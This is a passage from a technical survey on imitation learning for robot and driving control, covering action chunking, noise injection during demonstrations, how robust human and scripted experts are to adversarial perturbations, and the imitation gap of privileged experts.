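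The theorem also assumes that each chunk matches the actions some policy would take in a simulated system that the policy stabilises, though that system need not resemble the real one. A robot arm often satisfies the main condition because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to whatever position the policy commands. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while predicting long chunks but carrying out only the first action had much less effect. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking performed very badly.

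Chunking protects against the learner's own mistakes but makes the learner slower to respond to pushes. On the cambered road, a push in the first step of a ten-step chunk grows by a factor of 1,024 before the learner next observes the state.

Later experiments suggest that reducing compounding errors is only part of why chunking works in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On the 90 tasks in Libero-90, policies that used the current observation succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 89% for chunking policies and 94% for delayed ones. On the tool-hanging task the rates were 28%, 75% and 52%, so a delay alone did not always match chunking. Lazzati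 and colleagues attribute the rest of chunking's benefit to averaging, because a chunking policy in effect combines predictions made from observations of different ages.

Their theory covers smooth systems that need not damp disturbances. In the worst case, an ordinary policy's error grows as 2^H, while the bound for chunks or delays of k steps grows as (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, the growth factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still too large for the bound to be informative.

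*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) trained policies on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations from scripted experts. Compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions to execute open-loop only when there were 100 demonstrations. Whether the expert's action depended on more than the current state had a larger effect. The exponential lower bound therefore shows how badly errors can compound, but it is a poor prediction of what usually happens.

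Some newer robot policies choose from a finite list of rounded actions. Rounding adds an error that remains even if learning is perfect, and this error could also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the error's effect grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy satisfies a probabilistic smoothness condition.

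### Adding noise to actions or to recorded states

The other remedy is to include recoveries in the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning avoids exponential errors if the expert is stable and its states are spread out with a sufficiently smooth density. For a given error on the expert's states, the bound on how much worse the learner performs than the expert then grows only linearly with H. This holds even if the system is unstable without control.

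Adding noise to the expert's actions is a simple way to spread out the states. *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this while the expert demonstrates the task. On the cambered road, the expert at position x chooses −1.5x, DART carries out −1.5x + z with random noise z, and the car ends up somewhere new. The expert then chooses again from there, and the recording shows how it corrects the displacement. Every recorded pair (x, −1.5x) lies on the expert's true line, however large the noise.

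DART tunes the noise to resemble the errors of the learner it has trained so far. As *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains, the noise is Gaussian, and DART repeatedly adjusts its variance to reduce an upper bound on the mismatch between the noisy expert's runs and the learner's.

DART is less disruptive than DAgger because the expert stays in control throughout. On a simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by 5% during training, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less reward than the expert. When people taught a physical robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance by 62% on average over ordinary cloning.

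Zhang and colleagues found that the tuning is often unnecessary. They add noise of a fixed size σ to the executed actions in half of the demonstrations, and leave the other half clean. If the expert is stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's, summed over the run, is at most

constant · (H/σ²) · (squared error on the mixed demonstrations).

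The clean half matters because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system. A learner trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that depends on σ, however well it fits the data. The recorded label must also be the action the expert intended. On HalfCheetah, recording the noisy action instead was catastrophic at a high noise level, whereas recording the intended action improved performance. With intended actions as labels, this one-off procedure performed about as well as DAgger and DART on that task.

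The guarantee covers the learner's own mistakes, which can displace the system only through its actions. If a gust pushes the car in a direction that no steering error would, noise in the steering gives the learner no examples of how to recover. To learn that, it would need demonstrations in which the car is actually pushed.

Another common practice is to perturb the recorded states after the demonstration and keep the original labels, so a pair (s, π_e(s)) becomes (s + noise, π_e(s)). This requires no further work from the expert, but it assumes action invariance, meaning that the expert would have acted the same in the shifted state. Engineers who use the method may never state this assumption. The new pairs have the same form as ARIL's, but the perturbations are random instead of adversarial.

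Suppose the recorded positions on the cambered road have variance V around the centre, and an engineer adds independent noise with variance N to them. The straight line that best fits the new pairs has the slope

−1.5 · V / (V + N),

which is flatter than the expert's. The car returns to the centre only if the slope is steeper than −1, so N must be less than V/2. With N = V, the slope is −0.75 and the distance from the centre grows by 25% per step. If all the recorded cars stay exactly on the centre line, V is zero, and any amount of noise teaches the learner not to steer at all. DART would add recoveries to the same recordings, and the learner could find the correct slope of −1.5.

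Keeping the old label is correct when the noise represents a faulty sensor. It is also harmless for changes the expert would ignore, such as a slightly brighter image, so some methods regularise the learner only in directions irrelevant to the task. For a change in position, the engineer has to decide whether the noise represents a false reading or a real displacement.

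## How robust human demonstrators are

The usual argument for treating a person as a robust expert is that a human driver still recognises a stop sign with a sticker on it and stops, while a vision program may mistake the sign for something else. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) gives the example of an attacker altering a 45 speed limit sign so that a self-driving car reads 75 and accelerates. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which altering handwritten digits changed a network's answers but not people's.

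This argument supports a weaker property than action invariance. A driver who recognises the sign knows to stop, but recognition doesn't determine when they start braking or how hard they press the pedal, and invariance covers those choices too. A sticker is also only one kind of change, whereas an invariant expert must act the same under every allowed f, including one that an adversary has designed with human vision in mind. Invariance must also hold in every state, even when the sign is distant and only a few pixels wide or the driver has time for only a glance.

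### Faint perturbations and recognition

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering random patterns that interrupt further processing of the image. The participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Some photographs had perturbations from an attack on ten image-recognition networks at once, which changed each pixel by up to 0.125, twice the limit in Kalra and colleagues' attacks on robot-arm policies. As a control, other photographs had the same perturbation turned upside down, which had almost no effect on networks.

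People made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the upside-down control. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the answer the perturbation targeted more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture hard to see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported an increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points over the control. The experiment had the same number of participants in each group of images as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, so the figure probably comes from a new analysis of the same data rather than a replication.

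People do better when they have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally don't change people's answers when there is no time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the limit from the cat-or-dog task, people still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that some of the effect may come from the perturbation hiding details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

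Their other experiments used fainter perturbations, between 0.008 and 0.0625 per pixel, and had no time limit. About 390 people took part in each of the three main experiments. Participants saw two versions of a photograph side by side and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. On average, their choices matched the networks' in 53% to 57% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the experiment that compared perturbations towards two different categories, participants' choices matched in 52% of trials with the faintest perturbation. The choices of a network that the attacker had not used to make the perturbations matched in 85.3%.

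Yet people made few errors when they only had to classify a single perturbed image, even at 0.0625 per pixel, the budget Kalra and colleagues used. A faint perturbation seems to shift a person's impression slightly, which changes their answer only if they were already nearly undecided. Likewise, a small shift affects the braking program only near its 20 m threshold. A driver who is unsure whether a grey shape in the rain is a pedestrian may be close to such a threshold, unlike a driver in front of a clearly visible stop sign.

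### Perturbations that change what people see

People are much less robust if the adversary chooses the perturbation differently. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed images for 200 milliseconds to 119 people recruited online, who then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. They limited each perturbation by its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all 150,528 colour values in the image. The main limit was 30, while two photographs from the collection are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of size 30 does not affect what people recognise.

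Perturbations computed from an ordinary network barely changed people's answers. Perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network, which had been trained on perturbed images with their original labels, changed about 90% of people's answers. When these perturbations were aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that mean nothing to people, and attacks exploit those patterns. Adversarial training makes a network stop using many of them, so a successful attack has to change features that people also use.

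The size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference from the earlier experiments. A Euclidean size of 30 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.077 per colour value. This is less than the 0.125 that Elsayed and colleagues allowed, and only slightly more than the 0.0625 in the robot-arm attacks. So for people, as for cloned policies, the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. The comparison is not exact, because a Euclidean limit, unlike a per-pixel limit, lets the adversary concentrate the change on one object. Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that the two kinds of limit gave comparable results, which is weaker evidence than participants' answers.

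More time did not help much here, as the effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. A driver who sees a dog in the road as a crab because of a sensory perturbation takes the wrong action, since the dog is still there. This is true even if one argues that an altered image of a dog has become a picture of a crab when people look at it for most of a second and see a crab.

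Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations of the sizes common in robustness benchmarks for handwritten digits similarly changed people's answers. Their automated method looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One author also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on perturbation size. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

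| Largest change per pixel | Digits that changed, automated method | Digits that changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Every labeller gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The automated method missed many possible label changes, as the gap between 37% and 88% shows, so even the higher figures are lower bounds on what the best adversary could do. When the limit was on the number of altered pixels instead, the automated method changed the label of 55 of 100 digits, typically by altering about 25 pixels.

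Digits are bold strokes on a plain background, so a faint change cannot turn one into another, but it can sometimes alter what a photograph appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack in which a change of 0.063 per pixel made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. They also note that a perturbation of small Euclidean size can completely cover a small object. This could happen to a distant stop sign or a soda can at the far edge of a robot's view.

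### Agreement with the machine is a separate issue

Zhou and Firestone argue that human and machine judgements of adversarial images are closely related. In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess which label a network had given to an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that the network classified as familiar objects. With two labels to choose from, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When participants chose from 48 labels and were asked only what they saw, 90% of them picked the network's label more often than chance.

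Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on most of the images. The 90% figure includes everyone who did better than chance, however slightly, and they calculate that the same method would give 45% for blindfolded participants.

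They also ran five new experiments. Agreement was 49.8% with randomly chosen labels, but it fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance, when all the labels shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve. For some patterns that looked like television static, agreement was no better than chance.

The reanalysis is convincing evidence that people and networks mostly classify these images differently, but it does not show that people are invariant, because a person can disagree with the network and still answer differently than they would have on the clean image. Many of the patterns also had no clean version showing a recognisable object, so there is no π_e(s) to compare the answer with. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues are more relevant to the robust expert assumption, because the researchers started from clean images and counted how often people's answers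 changed.

### Driving speed in fog

Unlike these perception experiments, driving in fog requires people to control something, so it shows how an altered view affects a trained person's actions.

Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, concluded that drivers in fog underestimate their speed and therefore speed up. In one of their experiments, as The Independent reported, people tried to drive a simulated vehicle at set speeds along a winding road. They went faster as the scene changed from clear to misty to foggy.

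Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, found the opposite with a more realistic fog. Ten experienced drivers in a simulator had to hold a speed of 40, 60 or 90 km/h. They practised in clear conditions with feedback on their speed, but got no feedback during the test. The roadside was empty grass, with no trees or pedestrians to make them cautious. Since each target speed was the same in every visibility condition, an invariant driver would have driven equally fast in all of them.

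The simulator reduced visibility in two ways. In the fog conditions, distant objects lost more contrast than near ones, as in real fog. In the uniform conditions, everything lost the same amount of contrast, as if seen through a dirty windscreen. A separate group of twelve drivers only compared the speeds of moving scenes. The middle column of the table gives the speed at which each scene looked as fast to them as a clear reference scene, and the last column gives the speed the other group drove. Both are averages over the three target speeds.

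| View | Perception: speed that looked the same as the clear reference | Action: speed driven |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h (−16%) | 77.3 km/h (−9%) |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h (−36%) | 70.9 km/h (−17%) |
| Moderate uniform loss of contrast | 95.5 km/h (+47%) | 93.6 km/h (+10%) |
| Severe uniform loss of contrast | 95.2 km/h (+46%) | 101.3 km/h (+19%) |

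In fog, a slower scene looked as fast as the clear one, so the drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down. A uniform loss of contrast had the opposite effect. *Motion Perception*, a commentary on the newer study, points out that Snowden and colleagues had reduced contrast by the same amount at every distance. This difference explains most of the conflict between the two studies.

Pretto and colleagues suggest that fog hides the centre of the view, where the distant road is, and leaves the near road at the edges visible. People overestimate speed when they can see only the edges. To test this, the researchers created an "anti-fog" that hides near objects more than distant ones. With a target of 60 km/h, ten new drivers averaged 67.9 km/h in clear conditions, 53.1 km/h in fog and 104.4 km/h in anti-fog. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, a later paper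 on how people judge distance in fog, describes the effect on speed as established and reports that studies using several methods support the same explanation.

The perception results predict the direction of the change in driving speed but not its size. A moderate uniform loss of contrast raised the matching speed by 47% but the driven speed by only 10%. In the later experiments, where the same ten people did both tasks, fog lowered both speeds by about a fifth, but anti-fog doubled the matching speed and raised the driven speed by 54%. A researcher therefore cannot calculate how a demonstrator would act on a perturbed image just by measuring how the demonstrator perceives it.

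The driven speeds also do not give the expert sensitivity error directly, because that error compares single actions, here pedal movements, and speed results from many of them. A driver who misperceives the speed may press the pedal only slightly harder at each moment until the scene looks right, so a small sensitivity at each step can add up to a lasting error of 14 or 16 km/h.

The effect may be weaker on real roads. *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980) reports that on Britain's M4 motorway, the average speed of traffic in daylight fog hardly changed until visibility fell below a threshold. Drivers had speedometers and other cars to guide them. But an average can hide opposite changes by different drivers. Drivers also choose their own speed on a motorway, so their judgement of risk affects it too.

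### Remote driving with a delay

People who control a vehicle remotely see the world slightly late. The effect is similar to a shift in position. At 10 m/s, a 150-millisecond delay puts the car 1.5 m ahead of where it appears to be, and a 500-millisecond delay puts it 5 m ahead. A delay does not fit the definition of f exactly, because the image depends on an earlier state and not only on the current one.

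*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) compared delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds. Twenty-nine students with an average of 7.5 years' driving experience drove through a simulated city with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and slower cars to overtake. The longer delay did not significantly increase crashes, navigation errors, completion times or the intensity of braking and steering.

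This is encouraging, but it does not show that the drivers acted the same. A study of 29 people can easily miss a small difference, and steering and braking were slightly sharper at 150 milliseconds. Musicant and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on roads between towns, in which drivers made more strong steering movements at 150 milliseconds than at 50, and more still at 250.

Longer delays have large effects. Musicant and colleagues summarise a simulation by Brudnak in which a delay of 500 milliseconds reduced driving speed by 30%, increased the vehicle's deviation from its path by 148%, and increased its heading error by 180%.

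Slowing down may have been a sensible response to knowing that the picture was half a second old, whereas the drivers in the fog experiments slowed down because they misjudged their speed. Action invariance doesn't distinguish caution from error. A remote driver who kept to the normal speed despite the delay would be closer to invariance in this respect but would probably crash more often.

### Variation between repetitions

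People also act differently when nothing has changed. In a study by Pretto and colleagues, drivers' speeds varied by 9 km/h on average in clear conditions with a target of 60 km/h. A human demonstrator is therefore a stochastic expert, and only the distribution of their actions can be invariant. Some of the variation in speed probably reflects small differences in the situation, so drivers may vary less in exactly the same state.

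Suppose, for illustration, that each driver's speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 km/h. Two runs by the same driver in clear conditions would then differ by about 10 km/h on average. Fog lowered the average speed in this experiment by 14.8 km/h. If the standard deviation were the same in fog, the total variation distance between the clear and foggy distributions would be about 0.59 out of a possible 1.

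Small shifts take many runs to detect. With this much variation, measuring a change in one driver's average speed with a standard error of 1 km/h would take about 160 runs in each condition. Comparing averages can also miss part of the effect, since a perturbation may change how much the driver's behavior varies. Anti-fog, for example, raised the variation in speed from 9 to 17.6 km/h.

People vary much less when naming objects they can see clearly, as the near-perfect agreement on unaltered digits shows. A few repetitions may be enough for such tasks.

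### When a person is close to invariant

The assumption is most reasonable when the person chooses between a few very different actions, the relevant object is large and clearly visible, and the person has plenty of time to look, as when stopping at a nearby stop sign. The perturbation should also be faint, up to about 0.06 per pixel, and come from an attack on an ordinary network. Even then, the person remains somewhat sensitive to the perturbation wherever they are undecided, so ε_e is small but not zero.

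Kalra and colleagues attacked robot-arm policies with a pattern that had the same limit per pixel as the strongest one that people viewed without a time limit in the main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. Both patterns came from networks without adversarial training. An operator would therefore probably still find the cube or the soda can. But fitting a nut over a rod also requires judging position accurately, which choosing between "cat" and "dog" does not test. A faint pattern could leave the operator certain that the object is a nut but slightly wrong about where its edge is. An engineer could test this by showing operators the perturbed video and comparing their movements with those on the clean one.

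The assumption is much harder to defend in a worst-case guarantee, where f may be any perturbation within the budget. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers with perturbations of about the same average size as those in the robot-arm attacks.

This could be a particular problem for ARIL, which is a form of adversarial training. As the learner becomes more robust, attacks on it may come to resemble the attacks that affect people. A human expert's sensitivity to the adversary f_i could grow from round to round as the learner improves. Experiments on classifiers are not enough to infer this with confidence, but the possibility is a reason to measure the expert's response in late rounds as well as early ones.

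Time pressure also matters, so an engineer who relies on the assumption should say how long the expert would have had to look at f(s). A person labelling recorded images can study each one, while a person steering the kart from Ross and colleagues' experiment would get a new image every 200 milliseconds. But a driver sees a continuous scene, whereas the experiments on recognising objects and digits used still images. A pattern that stays in place while the road moves might be easy to ignore, which would make people more robust when driving than in these tests.

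Setting ε_e to zero is unsafe for tasks that depend on judging speed or distance by eye. In the first driving experiment by Pretto and colleagues, changes in visibility that no driver would mistake for a different road altered driving speed by 9% to 19%. The effect was larger in their second experiment. A simple remedy is to give the demonstrator an instrument that the perturbation does not affect. A driver who reads the speed from a speedometer can hold 60 km/h in fog, provided the adversary can't also change the speedometer.

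## How robust scripted, planned and trained demonstrators are

A program is easier to examine than a human demonstrator because an engineer can read its rules and query it on s and f(s) as often as necessary. Programmed experts are common in robotics. For example, *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used a separate hand-written controller for each Meta-World benchmark task and waypoints with motion planning for RLBench benchmark tasks.

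### Thresholds in scripted experts

Most scripts combine smooth control with a few thresholds, where a tiny change in the input can change the action completely. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes a simple example, the Autopilot for the CARLA driving simulator. The program checks an area ahead of the car for vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs. If the area is clear, one controller holds the speed at 6 m/s and another steers along the route. Otherwise, the program brakes fully and sets the steering to zero, even in a bend.

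Newer driving research often uses PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA that *DriveLM* (2023) documents in detail. At every step, PDM-Lite proposes a target speed and predicts where its own car and road users within 50 m will be over the next two seconds. If its car would overlap with a vehicle that is neither directly ahead nor behind, it sets the target speed to zero. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports target speeds of up to 20 m/s.

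CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.actors.grasping_policy* contains a script that makes a robot hand grip a cube with three fingertips and carry it to a goal. All positions in the script are in normalised units.

| Expert | Threshold | Change in the action |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | a hazard enters the area ahead | from normal driving to full braking with the wheel straight |
| PDM-Lite | a predicted overlap with another vehicle | target speed drops to 0, from as much as 20 m/s |
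| PDM-Lite | its own speed passes about 6 m/s | the deceleration limit used to set the target speed switches between 8.7 and 3.7 m/s² |
| CausalWorld script | the carried cube's height reads below −0.7 | the fingertips open from 0.038 to 0.1 from the centre of the grip |

Each threshold increases ε_e by roughly the size of its jump times the share of steps in which the adversary can push the reading across the threshold.

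For PDM-Lite, that share can be larger than the size of the perturbation suggests, because errors grow in its predictions. It predicts where other road users will be by assuming that they keep their current controls. If it overestimates a crossing car's speed by 0.5 m/s, it places the car about 1 m too far ahead after two seconds. A small speed error can therefore trigger a full stop even when the two cars would miss each other by almost a metre.

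PDM-Lite's recorded actions also change often. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that in about 40% of frames in their data, the target speed had changed by more than 0.1 m/s since the previous frame, or the direction to a point on the planned path had changed by more than 0.5°. A one-frame delay in PDM-Lite's input would therefore change its action this much in about 40% of states.

### Scripts with a memory

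The CausalWorld script goes through seven phases at 25 steps per second. In phase 0, the fingers move to a point above the cube, and the script stores the cube's horizontal position. It does not read this position again while it grips, lifts and carries the cube. According to a comment in the code, the robot would otherwise chase a target that it was itself moving.

During those later phases, false readings of the cube's horizontal position have no effect on the script's commands. In phase 0, a false reading shifts the commanded position by the full error. If the last reading of phase 0 is false, the script also keeps the error in memory, which shifts the commanded position by the same amount for the 150 steps of gripping and lifting, then by a decreasing amount over the 200 steps of carrying. These later shifts add up to about 250 times the shift on the step with the false reading.

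For an expert with a memory, ε_e can therefore mean two things. In the first, only the current reading is perturbed, and the memory comes from clean readings. In the second, the expert is compared with a copy that has received perturbed readings since the start of the run. The second fits ARIL's proof better because the proof uses the expert as a comparison policy that always acts on perturbed inputs.

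With memory, a single false reading can also set the script back by many steps. If the cube's height reads below −0.7 while the script is carrying it, the script returns to phase 0 and opens the grip. This rule is useful when the cube has really fallen. The fingertips carry the cube at a height of −0.4, so if the cube is about level with them, the reading must be more than 0.3 too low to trigger the rule. A smaller error would have no effect in a normal run. A larger one makes the robot drop the cube, and the robot then needs at least 275 more steps, or 11 seconds, before it can carry the cube again.

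### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

For some tasks, writing smoother rules cannot remove the jumps. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, and a deterministic, memoryless expert gets the car past it within a fixed number of steps from every starting point on a line across the road. The car passes on the left when it starts from the far left, and on the right when it starts from the far right.

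If the policy and the dynamics are continuous, moving the starting point gradually from left to right also changes the car's path gradually. But a path on the left can only turn into one on the right by going through the obstacle. From some starting point in between, the car would have to hit the obstacle or stop in front of it. An expert that always succeeds must therefore have a discontinuity.

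Control theorists have a more general version of this result. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) explains that when there are obstacles, no continuous feedback rule can bring a robot safely to its goal from every starting point. It adds that arbitrarily small adversarial disturbances can keep a robot that follows such a rule from reaching its goal, though perhaps only from a few exceptional starting points.

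An expert whose action jumps from one value to another can be exploited near the jump. Suppose the expert steers left if the car is left of the obstacle's centre and right otherwise, and each action moves the car 10 cm sideways. The car starts 5 cm right of centre, and the adversary can shift the position reading by up to 10 cm. It makes the first reading 5 cm left of centre, so a perfect copy of the expert steers left and ends up 5 cm left of centre. The adversary then makes the reading 5 cm right of centre, and the copy steers back. This repeats until the car hits the obstacle.

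If the approach takes 50 steps, the attacked copy takes the wrong action at every step, so ε_e is 1 when each step scores 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. In the expert's own run, the car is 15 cm to the right after the first step, and from then on no allowed shift can change the action. An engineer who used only the expert's recordings would therefore estimate a sensitivity of 1/50.

Berkane and colleagues address this with a controller that switches between heading for the goal and avoiding the obstacle. It uses *hysteresis*, meaning that it switches back at a different threshold. In the example, the expert could remember the side it chose and change only if the reading was more than 20 cm on the other side. The adversary could still determine the first choice, so the expert would not be invariant, but the car would pass safely on the chosen side.

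This expert now has memory, so a memoryless learner can't copy it in states where the action depends on the remembered side. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) also uses hysteresis. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) instead adds noise to the controlled system, which can push a robot away from the points where a smooth rule would get stuck.

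### Model predictive control

Planning does not always lead to jumps. In model predictive control (MPC), the expert plans several steps ahead, takes the first action, and replans from the new state. If the cost is quadratic and the dynamics and the limits on states and actions are linear, each plan solves a quadratic program.

*Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) states that if the cost is strictly convex in the planned actions, the best plan is a continuous, piecewise affine function of the state. Strict convexity means the expert never has to choose between two equally good plans. The plan is piecewise affine because the conditions for the best plan are linear equations as long as the same limits are active. The slope can change when a different set of limits becomes active.

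The expert on the cambered road is an example. The car's next position is 2x + b·a, where b measures how strongly the steering acts. Suppose the expert plans one step ahead and minimises

(2x + b·a)² + r·a²,

where r is the cost of steering. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = −2b·x / (b² + r).

With b = 1 and r = 1/3, this is the earlier rule, −1.5x. If the steering is limited to between −1 and 1, the slope is −1.5 up to 67 cm from the centre and zero beyond. A reading that is off by ε therefore changes the action by at most 1.5ε.

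But the slope can be steep. With weak steering (b = 0.1) and almost no penalty on steering, the rule is close to −20x, and the steering reaches its limit only 5 cm from the centre. An error of 10 cm in the position reading can then move the steering from one limit to the other. Against an adversary who can cause such an error, this continuous expert is about as sensitive as one with a threshold.

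The Lipschitz constant L of an MPC expert, which limits ε_e to Lε, is the largest slope in any region. The direct way to find L is to check every region, as *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) explains. The paper proves that computing L is APX-hard, so no efficient algorithm can approximate it arbitrarily closely unless P = NP. An engineer may still be able to compute L exactly for moderately sized problems. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) does so with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take very long to solve.

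The planner is no longer guaranteed to be continuous if it has to go around an obstacle, because the safe positions no longer form a convex set. A plan that passes on the left can be exactly as good as one that passes on the right, and a small change in the state then determines which is better.

### Trained policies

Reinforcement-learning experts are usually neural networks, and training them on clean states does not make them insensitive to perturbed ones. The attacks on simulated bodies described earlier, which made the HalfCheetah run backwards, targeted policies of this kind.

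A loss of reward under attack gives a lower bound on the expert's sensitivity. Apply the performance difference lemma to the attacked expert, π_e∘f, and let u be the most future reward that one unit of change in the action can cost. The expert then loses at most H·u·ε_e, so

ε_e ≥ (lost reward) / (H·u).

The HalfCheetah policy's reward fell by 7,777, or about 7.8 per step over the usual 1,000 steps. If u were 50, for example, the policy's action must have changed by at least 0.16 on average. This bound applies only to the states the attacked expert visited, and a learner under attack may visit others.

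An adversary can also make a trained policy behave in a particular way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes an adversary that learns from demonstrations of the behaviour it should induce, such as slowing a car down at a certain crossing. It then falsifies the policy's observations so that the policy behaves that way. The adversary does not need to know the policy's parameters, and one version of the attack works without observing the policy's actions. If the attack succeeds completely, the expert's action on the falsified observation f(s) is the target behaviour's action on s. The expert's sensitivity is then as large as the difference between the target behaviour and the expert's normal behaviour.

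Yamabe and colleagues prove that a policy is harder to manipulate if its actions are less sensitive to changes in the state, especially early in a run. Their defence therefore penalises this sensitivity during training, most strongly in the early steps of each run. Compared with a uniform penalty, it improved performance on the original task by 28.2% at similar robustness. A uniform penalty may reduce ε_e but produce a less competent expert, and a learner that copies this expert also performs worse.

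### Robustness does not automatically pass to the learner

Even if an expert is perfectly robust, a learner that imitates it may not be. Suppose a car has two readings of its sideways offset, x from a camera and y from satellite positioning, and the two agree in every recording. The expert steers by the rule −0.5x, so no perturbation of y affects its steering. A learner with the rule −0.25x − 0.25y fits the recordings perfectly, but its steering changes by 0.25 if an adversary shifts y by 1 m.

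The expert's robustness shows in the data only if they include states in which y is wrong. The engineer can create these states by shifting y and querying the expert again. The expert's output stays the same, so the only linear rule that fits all the outputs is −0.5x. If the expert's output does change slightly with y, that sensitivity can add to the learner's error.

ARIL would also teach the learner to ignore y even if the expert depended on y, so the learner's robustness to y does not come from the expert.

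### Experts that read the simulator's state

PDM-Lite and the CARLA Autopilot are *privileged* experts, meaning they read the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, while the learner drives from cameras and other sensors. The full state is s = (z, o), where z is the simulator's exact description and o is what the learner's sensors receive. If the expert uses only z and the adversary can change only o, then π_e(f(s)) = π_e(s) in every state, so ε_e = 0 and attacks on the camera cannot corrupt the labels.

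Wang and colleagues' bound can still be large. The expert acts on z and the learner on o, so realizability fails and the approximation error ε_a can be large. Label conflicts can also occur, even without an adversary.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the discrepancy between the privileged expert's policy and the learner's the *imitation gap*. They prove that if the learner's class contains every policy that depends only on o, and training minimises the cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicting probabilities), the learner ends up with

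π(a | o) = E[ π_e(a | s) | o ].

In other words, the learner averages the expert's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to it.

Such an average can be much worse than the best policy available to the learner. In one of their examples, there are four doors. Opening the first gives a reward of 1 but requires a code that the learner doesn't know. One of the other three, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The learner doesn't know, so it copies the expert by choosing among the three doors at random, which gives an average reward of −2/3. It would do better to work out the code by trial and error, but the expert never demonstrates this.

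The same happens when a task requires a search. Suppose a goal is at one end of a corridor, 10 steps to the left or right of the start, and the learner can see only one step ahead. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight there. Left and right are equally common in the demonstrations, so the learner moves at random until it can see an end of the corridor. This takes 81 steps on average, and reaching the goal takes about 10 more. A learner that walked in one direction until it could see one end, and turned round if the goal was not there, would need 19 on average.

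Weihs and colleagues propose that the learner imitate the expert only where it can reproduce the expert's actions from what it sees, and use reinforcement learning elsewhere. To find these places, they train an auxiliary policy to imitate the expert and compare its predictions with the expert's actions. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor task, they found that learners did best when the expert's view was most similar to the learner's.

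### Aligning a driving expert with its student

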